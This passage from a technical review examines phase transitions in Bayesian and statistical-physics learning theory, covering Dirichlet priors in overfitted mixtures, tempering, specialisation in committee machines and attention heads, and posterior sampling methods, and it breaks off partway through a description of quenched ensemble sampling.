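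The choice matters when someone uses the mixture to find groups in data. *Phase Transition in Variational Bayes Learning and Optimal Design of Prior Distribution* (Kaji, 2011) gives an example with three binary features, in which 40 percent of the samples are (1, 1, 0), 40 percent are (0, 1, 1) and 20 percent are (0, 1, 0). Three components, one for each pattern, fit perfectly, and so do two if the first has weight 0.6 and produces a 1 in the first position two thirds of the time. Both fits have the same likelihood, so whether the data are split into two groups or three depends only on the prior.

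The usual prior on the weights p_j is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of p_j^(α_j−1) over j. The density is uniform when every α_j equals 1. As p_j approaches zero, the density diverges if α_j is below 1 and vanishes if α_j is above 1.

Prior mass determines how much each option adds to λ. Suppose the truth is a single component and the model has two. If the surplus component has weight a and parameters unlike the true ones, the excess loss is proportional to a², so after n examples a must be below about n^(−1/2). The prior mass of that range is proportional to n^(−α/2), so emptying the component adds α/2 to λ. Its d parameters remain free and add nothing.

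If the two components instead share the weight, the weighted average of their parameters must be within n^(−1/2) of the true parameters, as a single component's parameters would have to be. The distance between the components can be as large as n^(−1/4), because first-order errors cancel in the average and the error in the density is proportional to the square of the distance. With d parameters, this adds d/4 to λ. Emptying a component adds less to λ when α/2 < d/4, that is, when α < d/2.

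In *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, Rousseau and Mengersen (2011) prove the corresponding theorem for any number of components, under smoothness and identifiability conditions. If every α_j is below d/2, then for any positive ε, the posterior probability that the k − k_0 surplus components have total weight below n^(−1/2+ε) approaches 1. If every α_j is above d/2, that probability approaches 0 and at least two components merge with non-negligible weights. They recommend small values of α because merged components make the weights unstable and hard to interpret. For components with a location and a scale, d = 2 and the threshold is 1.

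An exact value of λ is available for multinomial components, each of which gives the probabilities of L categories and so has d = L − 1 free parameters. Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, show that a two-component model of a single true multinomial has

λ = (L−1)/2 + min(α/2, (L−1)/4),

provided that every category has positive probability. The first term is the cost of the component that the truth needs, and the minimum is the cheaper of the two options for the surplus one. (A later formula in the same paper omits the first term below the threshold, but the theorem and its proof include it.) With two categories the threshold is α = 1/2, in agreement with the result for binomial mixtures in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (2012). With three categories it is 1, so a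 uniform prior on the weights lies exactly at the threshold.

### How sharp the threshold is

Both options fit the truth exactly, so they have the same loss and the odds between them depend only on powers of n. For one surplus component, the odds in favour of emptying are roughly n^(d/4 − α/2). They are about 5.6 million to 1 at n = 1,000 when d = 10 and α = 0.5, but only 2 to 1 at n = 1,000,000 when d = 1 and α = 0.4, although by the theorem they still grow without limit as n increases.

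By the same estimate, α must rise by 8.8/log n to move the odds from 9 to 1 for emptying to 9 to 1 against it. That is a rise of 1.27 at n = 1,000 and 0.64 at n = 1,000,000. The transition therefore sharpens very slowly as n grows, and becomes abrupt only as n goes to infinity.

One can also move between the two options without any increase in loss, so they are not phases separated by a barrier. After a change of variables, part of the excess loss in the multinomial model behaves like a²β⁴, where a is the surplus weight and β is the distance between the components. The exact solutions form a cross, a = 0 or β = 0, whose arms are the two options. At α = d/2 the arms contribute equally, the multiplicity rises to 2, and the posterior spreads the surplus weight about evenly on a logarithmic scale between n^(−1/2) and 1. Rousseau and Mengersen have no theorem for this case, but they conjecture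 that the posterior has no stable limit when all the α_j equal d/2.

### Why variational Bayes has a different threshold

People often fit mixtures with variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form. For mixtures, this form treats the parameters as independent of the hidden labels that record which component produced each example. *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation* (Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe, 2006) derived bounds on the resulting free energy for Gaussian components with known variance and unknown means in M dimensions. The threshold is α = (M + 1)/2, whereas Rousseau and Mengersen's condition with d = M gives M/2.

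The difference follows from Kaji's derivation. Under variational Bayes, an empty component can account for only a bounded number of examples, so its weight must be of order 1/n, instead of n^(−1/2) as under exact Bayes. The prior probability of a weight that small is proportional to n^(−α), so the penalty is α log n, twice the exact Bayes penalty.

Variational Bayes penalizes a duplicate component more than twice as heavily as the exact posterior does. In the exact posterior, moving one of two duplicates changes which examples it probably produced, and this dependence lets the pair separate to a distance of n^(−1/4). Variational Bayes can't represent the dependence, so it fits each duplicate as if the component had its own labelled data. Each of the M coordinates of the mean then adds ½ log n to the penalty. The split of weight between the two components, which the exact posterior leaves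 unconstrained, adds another ½ log n. This last term moves the threshold from M/2 to (M + 1)/2.

For two-dimensional data and α = 1.2, the exact posterior would therefore duplicate a real component, while variational Bayes would empty the surplus component. When α is above the variational Bayes threshold, the coefficient of log n in variational Bayes is half the number of parameters, as in the BIC, so the method loses the advantage of singular models.

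Kaji found that a second hyperparameter, b, matters in mixtures for binary data with M features. The prior on each feature's probability μ is a beta distribution proportional to μ^(b−1)(1−μ)^(b−1), which diverges at 0 and 1 when b < 1. A surplus component can therefore represent a single fixed pattern, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. Such a component adds (1/2 + Mb) log n to the free energy, compared with (M + 1)/2 · log n for an ordinary one and α log n for an empty one. When b < 1/2, the threshold for α therefore drops from (M + 1)/2 to 1/2 + Mb. With ten features and b = 0.1, it is 1.5 instead of 5.5.

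Statistical tests have to account for these transitions. *Testing Homogeneity for Normal Mixture Models* (2019) uses the variational free energy to test whether data come from one component or two. It derives the critical hyperparameter because the test statistic behaves differently above and below that value.

### Temperature as an effective sample size

The tempered posterior multiplies the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β and leaves the prior unchanged, so its density is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w). It equals the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1. In regression, assuming the wrong noise variance has the same effect as tempering. The log-likelihood is minus the squared error divided by twice the variance, so halving the assumed variance doubles β.

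If we replace L_n with the population loss, n and β appear only as the product nβ. The integral over a phase is then exactly what it would be with nβ examples at β = 1, and its negative logarithm is

nβL(w_α) + λ_α log(nβ) + c_α.

Two phases have equal free energy when nβΔL + Δλ log(nβ) + Δc = 0. This is the earlier equation with nβ in place of n, so the transition occurs at nβ = n_cr. For the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues predict a switch from 5-gon to 6-gon at 601 examples, so with 1,000 examples the predicted switch is at a β of about 0.6.

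Watanabe divides the free energy by β and writes the local version as nL(w_α) + (λ_α/β) log n. The temperature 1/β multiplies the complexity term λ_α log n, so raising the temperature favours simple phases. This form omits log β, which is harmless at a fixed temperature but not when β varies over several orders of magnitude.

This equivalence affects the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), Watanabe's method for estimating the free energy from samples at a single temperature. The free energy at β = 1 equals the average of nL_n under the tempered posterior at some intermediate β, which is close to 1/log n for large n. The WBIC therefore uses samples from a posterior with an effective sample size of n/log n. For Δλ = 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, n/log n doesn't reach the critical value of 9,118 until n is about 105,000. When n is between 9,118 and about 105,000, the ordinary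 posterior is mostly in the accurate phase, but the WBIC samples would come mostly from the simple phase, and the WBIC would estimate the simple phase's free energy.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Replacing L_n with L hides the sampling noise, which depends on more than the product nβ. The noise in n(L_n − L) grows like √n, and tempering multiplies it by β, so it is √β times the noise from an untempered sample of nβ examples. At n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the noise in the log-odds is about a third of what it would be with 1,000 untempered examples, so the location of a transition varies less between datasets.

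The average constant also changes with β. In a regular model that contains the truth, the random part of the remainder is −β/2 times a chi-squared variable, so its mean is −βλ. If this holds for both phases in the example with Δλ = 10, and no other constants matter, the phases tie at nβ ≈ 7,990 when β = 1 and at nβ ≈ 9,118 as β approaches 0.

The equivalence is worse for predictions. Watanabe gives the average generalisation error of the tempered posterior as

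L(w_0) − S + (1/n)[(λ − ν(β))/β + ν(β)],

where S is the entropy of the true distribution and ν(β) is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log-likelihood of an example varies over the posterior. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, and the error is d/(2n) at any fixed β. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.1 this is a tenth of the error that 1,000 examples would give. Tempering changes which phase has most of the posterior mass, but it does not discard information about where the minimum within a phase lies.

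The comparison between raising β and adding examples fails for large β. As β goes to infinity at fixed n, the posterior concentrates on the maximum likelihood parameters, which best fit the sample, including its noise. Infinitely many real examples would instead identify the parameters that best fit the true distribution.

Some researchers temper the prior as well, so β also multiplies part of Δc and the equivalence fails even without noise. With a tempered prior, the TMS switch at n = 1,000 would come at β ≈ 0.53 instead of 0.6.

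### Peaks in the response to temperature

Sean Plummer (not the Martyn Plummer who worked with Drton) studied three small models by varying β in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026). The paper starts from the fact that, for any quantity f(w) with a finite posterior average, the derivative of that average with respect to β is the covariance of f with the total log-likelihood. The average can therefore change quickly only if f or the log-likelihood varies widely over the posterior. Physicists call a measure of such variation a susceptibility, which Plummer defines as β times the posterior variance of f.

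Plummer sampled each model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of methods to which the No-U-Turn sampler belongs, at values of β spread logarithmically over several orders of magnitude. The measured quantities depend only on the predicted distribution or on how many parts of the model are active:

| Model | Quantity f | Change as β increases | Where the susceptibility peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
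| Gaussian mixture with means μ and −μ | \|μ\| | One configuration of the components dominates | Between the symmetric and asymmetric regimes |
| Reduced-rank regression | Second singular value of the coefficient matrix | Falls towards zero | Near the loss of rank |
| Two-layer network with ten hidden units | Effective number of active units | Falls below ten | Where configurations with different numbers of active units coexist |

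The effective number of units is (Σs_j)²/Σs_j², where s_j is the size of unit j's input weight times the size of its output weight. It equals ten if all ten units contribute equally and one if only one contributes.

Plummer reports that the averages change smoothly and calls the behaviour "phase-transition-like". This is expected, since at fixed n the averages of such quantities have no jumps or kinks in β. The peaks therefore mark crossovers. A peak alone doesn't show that two separate phases compete there, because a regular model with a single minimum can also produce one. An example is a Gaussian with unknown mean w and variance one, with a standard normal prior on w and a sample whose average is zero. The tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 + nβ), and the susceptibility of w² is 2β/(1 + nβ)². This peaks at nβ = 1, where the data begin to outweigh the prior, although there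 is only one phase.

A similar effect may explain part of Plummer's results. In internal model selection, raising nβ moves the posterior towards more complex phases, but here it reduced the rank in the regression and the number of active units in the network. At very small β the posterior is close to the prior, which keeps all ten units active but is not concentrated near any minimum of the loss. Raising β then removes structure that the data do not support. The symmetric mixture raises a different doubt, because if the prior treats μ and −μ alike, the exact posterior has equal mass on both at every temperature. A chain that settles on one of them therefore shows a limit of the sampler, not a broken symmetry in the posterior.

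A histogram of f at the peak would be more informative, because two competing phases should produce two separate clusters of values. Repeating the runs with more data would test whether the peak stays at the same nβ. With two fixed phases, a larger n only moves the same curve to smaller β, so the peak would not become sharper on a logarithmic scale.

### Weight decay and the difference between a minimum and an integral

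Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the squared size of the weights. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda study how the lowest penalised loss depends on the penalty strength γ in linear networks with noisy hidden units, as in dropout. There are two regimes: a trivial one where all weights are zero at the minimum, and one where the network learns something.

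Linear regression has no transition between the two phases. A network with one hidden layer has a second-order transition where γ equals the length of the vector E[xy], which measures the correlation between inputs and outputs. In the limit of infinite depth, the network is trivial for any positive γ.

A simplified loss shows why the transition becomes first-order in deeper networks. If there are D hidden layers and all the weights have the same size b, the loss apart from a constant is

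c_0 b^(2D+2) − c_1 b^(D+1) + γc_2 b²,

with positive constants when inputs and outputs are positively correlated. For D = 1 the last two terms are both quadratic, so the origin stops being a minimum as soon as γ is small enough, and b grows continuously from zero. For D ≥ 2 the penalty dominates near the origin, which remains a local minimum for every positive γ, and the best solution appears some distance away.

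For three weights and a true slope of 1, with the loss ½(abc − 1)² + (γ/2)(a² + b² + c²), the transition occurs at γ ≈ 0.397, where the product abc that minimizes the loss jumps from 0 to 1/2. In Ziyin and Ueda's experiments, the transition occurred near γ = 0.45 with one hidden layer, close to the predicted value, and near 0.15 with two. Tanh networks, whose activation function is smooth, behaved the same way. The argument may not cover ReLU networks, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

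The calculation takes a limit, so these are real discontinuities, which do not occur in a posterior at finite n. A normal prior with variance s² contributes ‖w‖²/(2s²) to the negative log posterior. Dividing by n gives weight decay with γ = 1/(ns²). If the prior is fixed, γ shrinks as data accumulate. To keep γ fixed, the prior's variance must shrink in proportion to 1/n. Ziyin and Ueda take this kind of limit, in which the integral over parameters reduces to the minimum of the penalised loss. Loss and penalty then both grow in proportion to n, and the λ log n term becomes negligible beside them.

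The penalty can also change which phases exist. In the model f(x) = abx, for example, a large enough γ turns the saddle at the origin into a minimum.

The minimum of a penalised loss does not depend on the volume of parameter space around it, so minimising that loss does not favour a phase for being degenerate. In the one-weight model with a uniform prior, minimising the population loss selects the accurate phase at every n, while the posterior favours the degenerate one up to about n = 1,900. For the polygons, minimising the penalised loss would switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about n = 134, where the loss gap begins to outweigh the difference in the prior term (2.7535/0.02055). The free energy formula puts the switch at n = 601.

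Ziyin and Ueda identify the trivial regime with posterior collapse, a failure in which the learned posterior equals the prior. Their theorem shows that in this regime the posterior density peaks where the prior does, but at finite n most of the posterior mass can lie elsewhere. If the prior is fixed, γ eventually falls below the threshold as n grows.

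## Sharp transitions in the limit of large networks

In physics, a phase transition requires a singularity in the free energy, such as a jump in one of its derivatives. A fixed network whose posterior switches phases at a finite sample size has no such singularity. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives the standard argument. The free energy of a finite system is computed from the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, one for each state. This sum is positive and smooth, so its logarithm is also smooth. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) applies the same reasoning to integrals, such as the marginal likelihood of a network with finitely many parameters.

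Physicists were slow to agree that a singularity requires an infinite system. At a meeting in 1937, they could not settle whether sums of this kind explain sharp transitions, so the chairman, Kramers, put the question to a vote.

Adding data to a fixed network is like cooling a system of fixed size, so it does not provide the infinite limit that a sharp transition needs. Letting the amount of data n go to infinity can create singularities as another quantity varies, as in the model that predicts a number as w², but the posterior switches phases at a finite n_cr. The relative width of this switch shrinks roughly like 1/Δλ, which suggests letting the number of parameters grow as well.

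### Growing the data and the network together

Suppose the inputs have D dimensions and the sample size is n = αD. In the proportional limit, n and D go to infinity while their ratio α stays fixed.

For example, linear regression with D weights is a regular model, so λ = D/2 and the complexity term is (D/2) log n. If each weight has a standard normal prior and the prediction is w·x/√D, the actual penalty is close to (D/2) log(1 + n/D) when n is well above D. The difference, about −(D/2) log D, is part of the "constant" in the free energy, which depends on D but not on n. At a fixed ratio α = n/D, the penalty and the misfit are then both D times some function of α.

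The log-odds between two phases therefore have the form D·g(α). If g crosses zero with a slope of 1, the odds shift from 9:1 in favor of one phase to 9:1 in favor of the other as α changes by 4.4/D. That window is 0.44 wide for D = 10 and 0.00044 wide for D = 10,000. Differences between datasets typically change the log-odds by order √D, which moves the crossing by order 1/√D. In the limit of large D, the posterior jumps from one phase to the other at the same critical ratio for almost every dataset.

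The relevant ratio depends on the architecture. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) let a network's width grow in proportion to its input dimension D. The number of weights then grows like D², and they find a discontinuous transition at a critical value of n/D².

### Teachers, students and overlaps

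Most of these calculations use what *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) calls the teacher–student scenario. A teacher network with random weights labels random inputs, and a student infers the weights from these examples. In the Bayesian version, the student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights, so the posterior uses the correct model and prior.

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, study a teacher with K hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the D inputs and outputs its sign, and the network outputs the majority vote. The student has KD weights, but a K-by-K matrix of overlaps is enough to describe what it has learned:

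Q_jk = (1/D) Σ_i w*_ij w_ik,

where w*_ij is the teacher's weight from input i to unit j and w_ik is the student's weight from input i to unit k. Physicists call a quantity like this, whose value distinguishes the phases, an order parameter.

A single unit shows how the overlap determines the phase. Among weight vectors of a fixed length, the share whose overlap with the teacher is R scales as (1 − R²)^(D/2). The entropy is the logarithm of this share per dimension, ½ log(1 − R²). The fit term is roughly α times the average log-likelihood of an example. The posterior mass at overlap R is then about exp(D × [entropy + fit]), so for large D nearly all of it is at the overlap that maximizes entropy + fit. This maximum is the free entropy, which is minus the free energy divided by D. A higher overlap improves the fit but lowers the entropy, and more data gives the fit more weight.

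An exact calculation has to average log Z_n over datasets. Aubin and colleagues show that the limit of this average, divided by D, is

sup over r, inf over q of [ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − ½Tr(rq)].

Here q is the overlap matrix, r is an auxiliary matrix, ψ depends on the prior and Ψ on the labels.

### Hidden units that stop behaving alike

With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the transition is at α ≈ 2.04. Below this ratio, the student's best estimates of the two weight vectors are identical, because there is not yet enough data to tell the teacher's two vectors apart. Above it, each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit, which is called specialisation. The difference between the units grows continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order.

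For large K the natural control parameter is n/(KD), the number of examples per weight. An unspecialised student can still learn the average of the teacher's weight vectors, and knowing this average perfectly gives an error rate of arccos(2/π)/π, or about 0.28. Learning the average requires determining only D numbers instead of KD, so the available volume of weight space shrinks much less.

A specialised solution first appears as a local maximum of the free entropy at about 7.17 examples per weight. At about 7.65, its free entropy exceeds that of the unspecialised solution, and the error of the optimal predictor drops abruptly from its plateau of 0.28 in a first-order transition. This change in the dominant solution is much like internal model selection.

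A practical algorithm may not make the same jump as the posterior. Aubin and colleagues analysed approximate message passing, which researchers conjecture to be the best efficient algorithm for this problem. For large K it stays on the plateau beyond 7.65, and they conclude that it cannot reach the optimal error until n/D is at least of order K². Some other networks are easier to train. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) also finds specialisation when the number of samples is proportional to the number of weights, and its theory accurately predicts the test error of networks trained by gradient descent.

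Small changes to the architecture can change the order of the transition. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* studies hidden units with graded outputs and finds a second-order transition for two units and a first-order one for three or more. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds that the transition with ReLU units is continuous even when the number of hidden units K is large. Aubin and colleagues show that linear networks do not specialise.

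### Specialisation of attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention heads, which compute weighted averages over the tokens of a sequence. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (November 2026) asked how much data a model needs before its heads take on different roles. They adapted a task from *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, in which Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) had studied the same model during training.

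Each sequence has L tokens, which are vectors of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal built from a few hidden directions, or features, and the model has to output that token. Each of its H heads has one trainable vector. The head scores every token by its dot product with this vector, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the average over heads. Training minimises the squared error plus a weight penalty of strength γ, and n/D stays fixed as both grow.

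In one version, the signal has a constant feature and a second feature whose sign flips at random between sequences. With two heads and a large enough penalty, both heads learn only the constant feature at first. Above a critical ratio they split, and each handles one sign of the flipping feature. The split is continuous, which makes it a second-order transition. With a weak penalty there can be a phase in between where the heads differ only because they fit different noise, so differences between heads are not evidence that the model has learned different features.

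In another version, several features have random Gaussian coefficients with different variances. The heads recover the features in a series of second-order transitions, starting with the feature whose coefficient has the largest variance. Catteau and colleagues trained the model from random starting points with D between 2,000 and 6,000, and the overlaps and errors matched the theory.

They also calculated what a Bayes-optimal learner could do. It knows how the data arise and has to infer only the hidden directions. Since the labels identify the informative tokens, this amounts to finding the directions in which those tokens vary more than noise would. A feature with variance s becomes detectable at

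α = 1/s².

For variances of 5 and 4, the thresholds are 0.04 and 0.0625, or 160 and 250 sequences when D = 4,000. At α = 1 the optimal learner's overlaps with the two features are 0.80 and 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

The trained attention model needs more data than this. Its thresholds depend on the penalty and generally have to be computed numerically, but there is a simple formula when γ is large. Zero weights are a saddle of the population loss, which falls with curvature C along the direction of the first feature. The penalty turns this saddle into a minimum until α reaches γ/C. For a single feature, expanding the loss around zero gives

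C = s(L − 1)(L − 2)/(HL³).

With s = 8, five tokens, two heads and γ = 3, C is 0.384 and the predicted threshold is about 7.8. In simulations with these settings, specialisation occurred close to the predicted ratio. The Bayes-optimal threshold is far lower, at 1/64, or about 0.016, and much of the gap comes from the strong penalty.

When the model trains on a continuous stream of new data without a penalty, the overlap grows like e^(Cτ) with training time τ, so a larger C means an earlier escape from the saddle as well as a lower threshold.

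The attention model's transitions are not posterior transitions, because training minimises a penalised loss without accounting for volume. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to internal model selection. It calculates a posterior over the attention patterns of a single head that has to copy the previous token, accounting for how many weight settings produce each pattern. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, which is a first-order transition. Without the softmax, there is a second-order transition to uniform attention, followed by a gradual change to copying. Posterior sampling and training with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, both supported the calculation.

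### Does a real language model have such a transition?

Catteau and colleagues also trained a small version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. They measured how often the best single attention head linked a word to its grammatical parent. This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. Models trained on small datasets overfitted early.

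This is suggestive, but the experiment used only one model size, and they acknowledge that a finite network can't have a singularity. In a true phase transition, the rise should become steeper in larger models once the dataset size is divided by the right power of the model size. They suggest repeating the experiment at several model sizes to find that scaling. The critical dataset size also depended on the learning rate, because they stopped training when the validation loss was lowest. The four most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same dataset size, not one after another as in the solvable model.

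The 2021 review *The Shape of Learning Curves* cites two physicists who expected the transition to be more gradual in practice, even where the theory predicts a sharp one.

### How the two theories compare

| | Singular learning theory | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Examples, with the network fixed | Examples and dimension together |
| Measure of complexity | Learning coefficient λ | Entropy at each value of the overlap |
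| A phase | Region around a minimum of the population loss | Local maximum of the free entropy |
| Typical data | Any distribution that meets Watanabe's conditions | Random inputs from a known distribution |
| Change in posterior mass | Smooth at finite n | Singular at a critical ratio |

The definitions of a phase can conflict. A saddle of the population loss can't represent a phase under Chen and colleagues' conditions, but an unspecialised phase can be located at a saddle, as it is in the attention model with Gaussian features.

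Watanabe proved the free energy expansion for a fixed model, but the step from there to a transition at finite n is an approximation. In the proportional limit the transition itself follows from the formula for the free entropy, so what matters is whether that formula is right. Physicists usually derive it with the replica method. The average of log Z is hard to calculate, but the average of Z^k is manageable for whole numbers k, because it describes k copies of the student trained on the same data. The method extends the result to k = 0, using

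E[log Z] = lim (E[Z^k] − 1)/k as k → 0.

Neither this extension nor replica symmetry, the usual assumption that all the copies are interchangeable, is rigorous in general. Aubin and colleagues used a different method to prove the formula for a fixed number of hidden units, given one technical assumption. Catteau and colleagues assume replica symmetry for a non-convex loss, where no general proof exists, and support it with simulations. They warn that the assumption is least reliable when the penalty is weak.

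### Is there a link to the learning coefficient?

No published work appears to derive any of these critical ratios from learning coefficients. Catteau and colleagues do not calculate the local learning coefficient for their own model, though they cite studies that use it.

The learning coefficient λ and the entropy are related. The volume of parameters with excess loss below ε scales as ε^λ, so for small ε the entropy per dimension is about (λ/D) log ε, and λ/D is its slope against log ε near a perfect solution. A transition at a finite ratio happens well before the loss is that small, so its location depends on the whole entropy curve. Watanabe's theorem also doesn't apply to the committee machine, because its sign units make the likelihood non-analytic.

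*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves results that might help with large networks. At any local minimum of an analytic population loss, the rank of the matrix of second derivatives is at most 2λ. For realisable truths, the paper also bounds the number of distinguishable loss functions near a global minimum in terms of λ, without explicit dependence on the number of parameters. These results describe the neighbourhood of a minimum and do not predict a critical ratio.

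*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) makes a different connection to physics by identifying the singular fluctuation with the second derivative of the free energy in β. This is wrong as stated, because it equates the sum of the variances of the examples' log-likelihoods with the variance of their total. In a regular model with d parameters that contains the true distribution, the sum approaches d, while the variance of the total approaches d/2. The experiments use models of fixed size, and in a Gaussian mixture with 200 examples the measured fluctuation fell smoothly as β increased.

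## Finding phases and transitions by sampling the posterior

For a finite network with no exact solution, the most direct way to find which phase dominates is to sample the posterior and count the samples in each phase. But the counts are only as accurate as the sampler, and samplers tend to fail where a transition is sharp.

### Counting samples by phase

The procedure requires a list of phases and a rule that assigns each parameter to one of them. For the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues assigned phases by counting polygon corners and positive biases. One then fixes a sample size n or an inverse temperature β, generates several datasets, runs several Markov chains on each, and sorts the samples by phase. A Markov chain moves through parameter space in random steps, chosen so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior mass. The share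 of samples in a phase estimates its occupancy, and one compares this estimate with the share predicted from the local free energies.

Repeating this over a range of n or β gives a measured and a predicted curve for each phase. A global transition occurs where the two leading curves cross.

Symmetries make the samples harder to sort, because two polygons that differ only by a rotation or by the order of their features are the same solution but can have very different weights. Chen and colleagues therefore compared two samples by counting the biases that differ in sign and adding a distance between the weight matrices. To compute this distance, they rotated each matrix to put one of its columns on the horizontal axis, relabelled the columns in anticlockwise order, and took the smallest distance over all choices of column.

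Plummer's more general rule is to use only quantities that take the same value at any two parameters with the same predicted distribution. In a mixture with means μ and −μ, this allows |μ| but not μ. Quantities that follow the rule cannot distinguish two phases that make identical predictions. At the end of Carroll's rotation experiment, for example, the one-neuron and two-neuron configurations both represent the true function exactly, so they differ only in their weights.

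### Chains that cannot cross

A chain that moves in small steps must cross the loss barrier between two phases. In the one-weight model with minima at −1 and 1, the barrier has height 1 and the phases tie at about n = 1,900. At that n, the posterior density at the top of the barrier is lower than at either minimum by a factor of about e^1900. A chain that starts near −1 will stay there, so its samples show where it started instead of which phase has more mass.

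Chen and colleagues saw this happen at n = 4,000, where the 6-gon should have almost all the posterior mass according to the free energy formula. But most of their chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, and the measured share of 6-gons depended mainly on how many chains had started in the 6-gon phase.

They checked for this problem by plotting the loss and phase label of every sample in order. A chain is suspicious if its losses stay in a narrow band or if it never visits a phase that other chains visit. At n = 1,000 all six chains passed, each visiting the less probable phases as well as the 6-gon.

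This makes the theory harder to test, because the free energy formula is most reliable when the basins are deep and their minima have nearly equal loss, and deep basins also trap chains. The switch from 5-gon to 6-gon was testable because it happens at a sample size where chains can still move between basins.

### More starting points

Running many chains from random starting points helps find phases, but the fraction of chains that settle in each phase need not match its posterior probability. If chains in the one-weight model start uniformly between −2 and 2, half of them settle in each phase whatever the sample size n, while the posterior probability shifts from the left phase to the right one as n grows.

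It is better to start some of the extra chains in each known phase. If all the chains end up with the same occupancies, they are probably crossing freely between phases, but if they disagree, the occupancies are unreliable. Even if they agree, there may be a phase that no chain has reached.

### Parallel tempering

Barriers shrink when the temperature rises, because the density at the top of a barrier of height h is lower by a factor of exp(nβh). Parallel tempering, also called exchange Monte Carlo, exploits this by running copies of the chain, called replicas, at a ladder of inverse temperatures from near 0 up to 1. Each replica first moves by itself for a while. The algorithm then proposes to swap the parameters of neighbouring replicas. If they have inverse temperatures β_1 < β_2 and energies E_1 and E_2, where the energy is nL_n, it accepts the swap with probability

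min(1, exp[(β_2 − β_1)(E_2 − E_1)]).

It always accepts if the colder replica has the higher energy. This rule keeps every replica's long-run distribution correct.

*Rugged free-energy landscapes in disordered spin systems* (2011) describes how this helps. A trapped configuration moves up the ladder until it is hot enough to cross the barriers quickly, and by the time it returns to its original temperature, it no longer depends on where it started. Neighbouring temperatures have to be close enough for swaps to succeed. For the polygons at n = 4,000, a replica with β = 0.15 has an effective sample size of 600. Ordinary chains already cross the barriers at that size, so a fairly short ladder might be enough.

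The ladder also gives the free energy. If Z(β) is the integral of exp(−βnL_n) times the prior, then

Z(β_2)/Z(β_1) = the average of exp[−(β_2 − β_1)nL_n] over samples at β_1.

Since Z(0) = 1, multiplying these ratios gives Z at every rung. *Measuring free energy in parallel tempering Monte Carlo* (2015) tests this kind of exponential averaging on a three-dimensional spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet. *Fast Bayesian Deconvolution using Simple Reversible Jump Moves* (2020) uses a related estimator, bridge sampling, to get the free energy and the posterior at every temperature from one run. *Bayesian Spectral Deconvolution of X-Ray Absorption Near Edge Structure* (2022) applies exchange Monte Carlo to X-ray spectra.

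Parallel tempering can still fail if the hot replicas almost never land in the accurate phase. With Δλ = 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the odds against that phase exceed 10^25 to 1 near nβ = 1,000. A hot replica can move freely and still never reach it, so swaps cannot carry samples of that phase to the colder replicas. The resulting error is one-sided, because the simple phase appears to dominate for longer than it really does.

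### Measuring each phase separately

If the phases are known, there is no need to cross between them. Thermodynamic integration computes each local free energy from chains that stay inside one phase. Differentiating log Z(β) gives minus the average energy at β, so integrating from the prior to the posterior gives

F_n(α) = −log(prior mass of α) + ∫₀¹ E_{β,α}[nL_n] dβ,

where E_{β,α} is the average over the tempered posterior restricted to phase α. In practice one runs a chain at each of several temperatures, rejects any step that leaves the region, and adds up the averages. The prior mass comes from drawing parameters from the prior and counting.

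The formula also shows where the complexity term comes from. Once nβ is large, the average energy exceeds nL_n(w_α) by about λ_α/β. Integrating this excess from β = 1/n to 1 gives λ_α log n. Every tenfold range of β contributes about 2.3λ_α, so the temperatures should be spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

This method also measures the constant c_α. For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, that measurement would replace the rough estimate of Δc from the prior density. It would have to be accurate, because the crossing between the two is sensitive to small errors in the free energy. The method can't find a phase that is missing from the list, and a chain can still get stuck in one basin of a region that contains several.

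### Quenched Ensemble Sampling

A method from September 2026 replaces the temperature ladder with a falling limit on the energy. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, starts from nested sampling, an older algorithm that draws from the prior subject to the energy being below a ceiling E and then keeps lowering the ceiling. That hard limit makes gradient-based sampling difficult, because below the ceiling the density follows the prior, whose slope usually says nothing about the loss. Yallup softens it by sampling from

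prior(w) × (E − U(w))²

wherever the energy U = nL_n is below E, and zero elsewhere. The density now falls smoothly to zero at the ceiling, and its gradient pushes particles downhill.

The algorithm works with a population of particles, typically 1,000:

1. Draw the particles from the prior and set an initial ceiling.
2. Lower the ceiling from E to E′, stopping when reweighting the particles would reduce their effective number to a set fraction, such as 95 percent.
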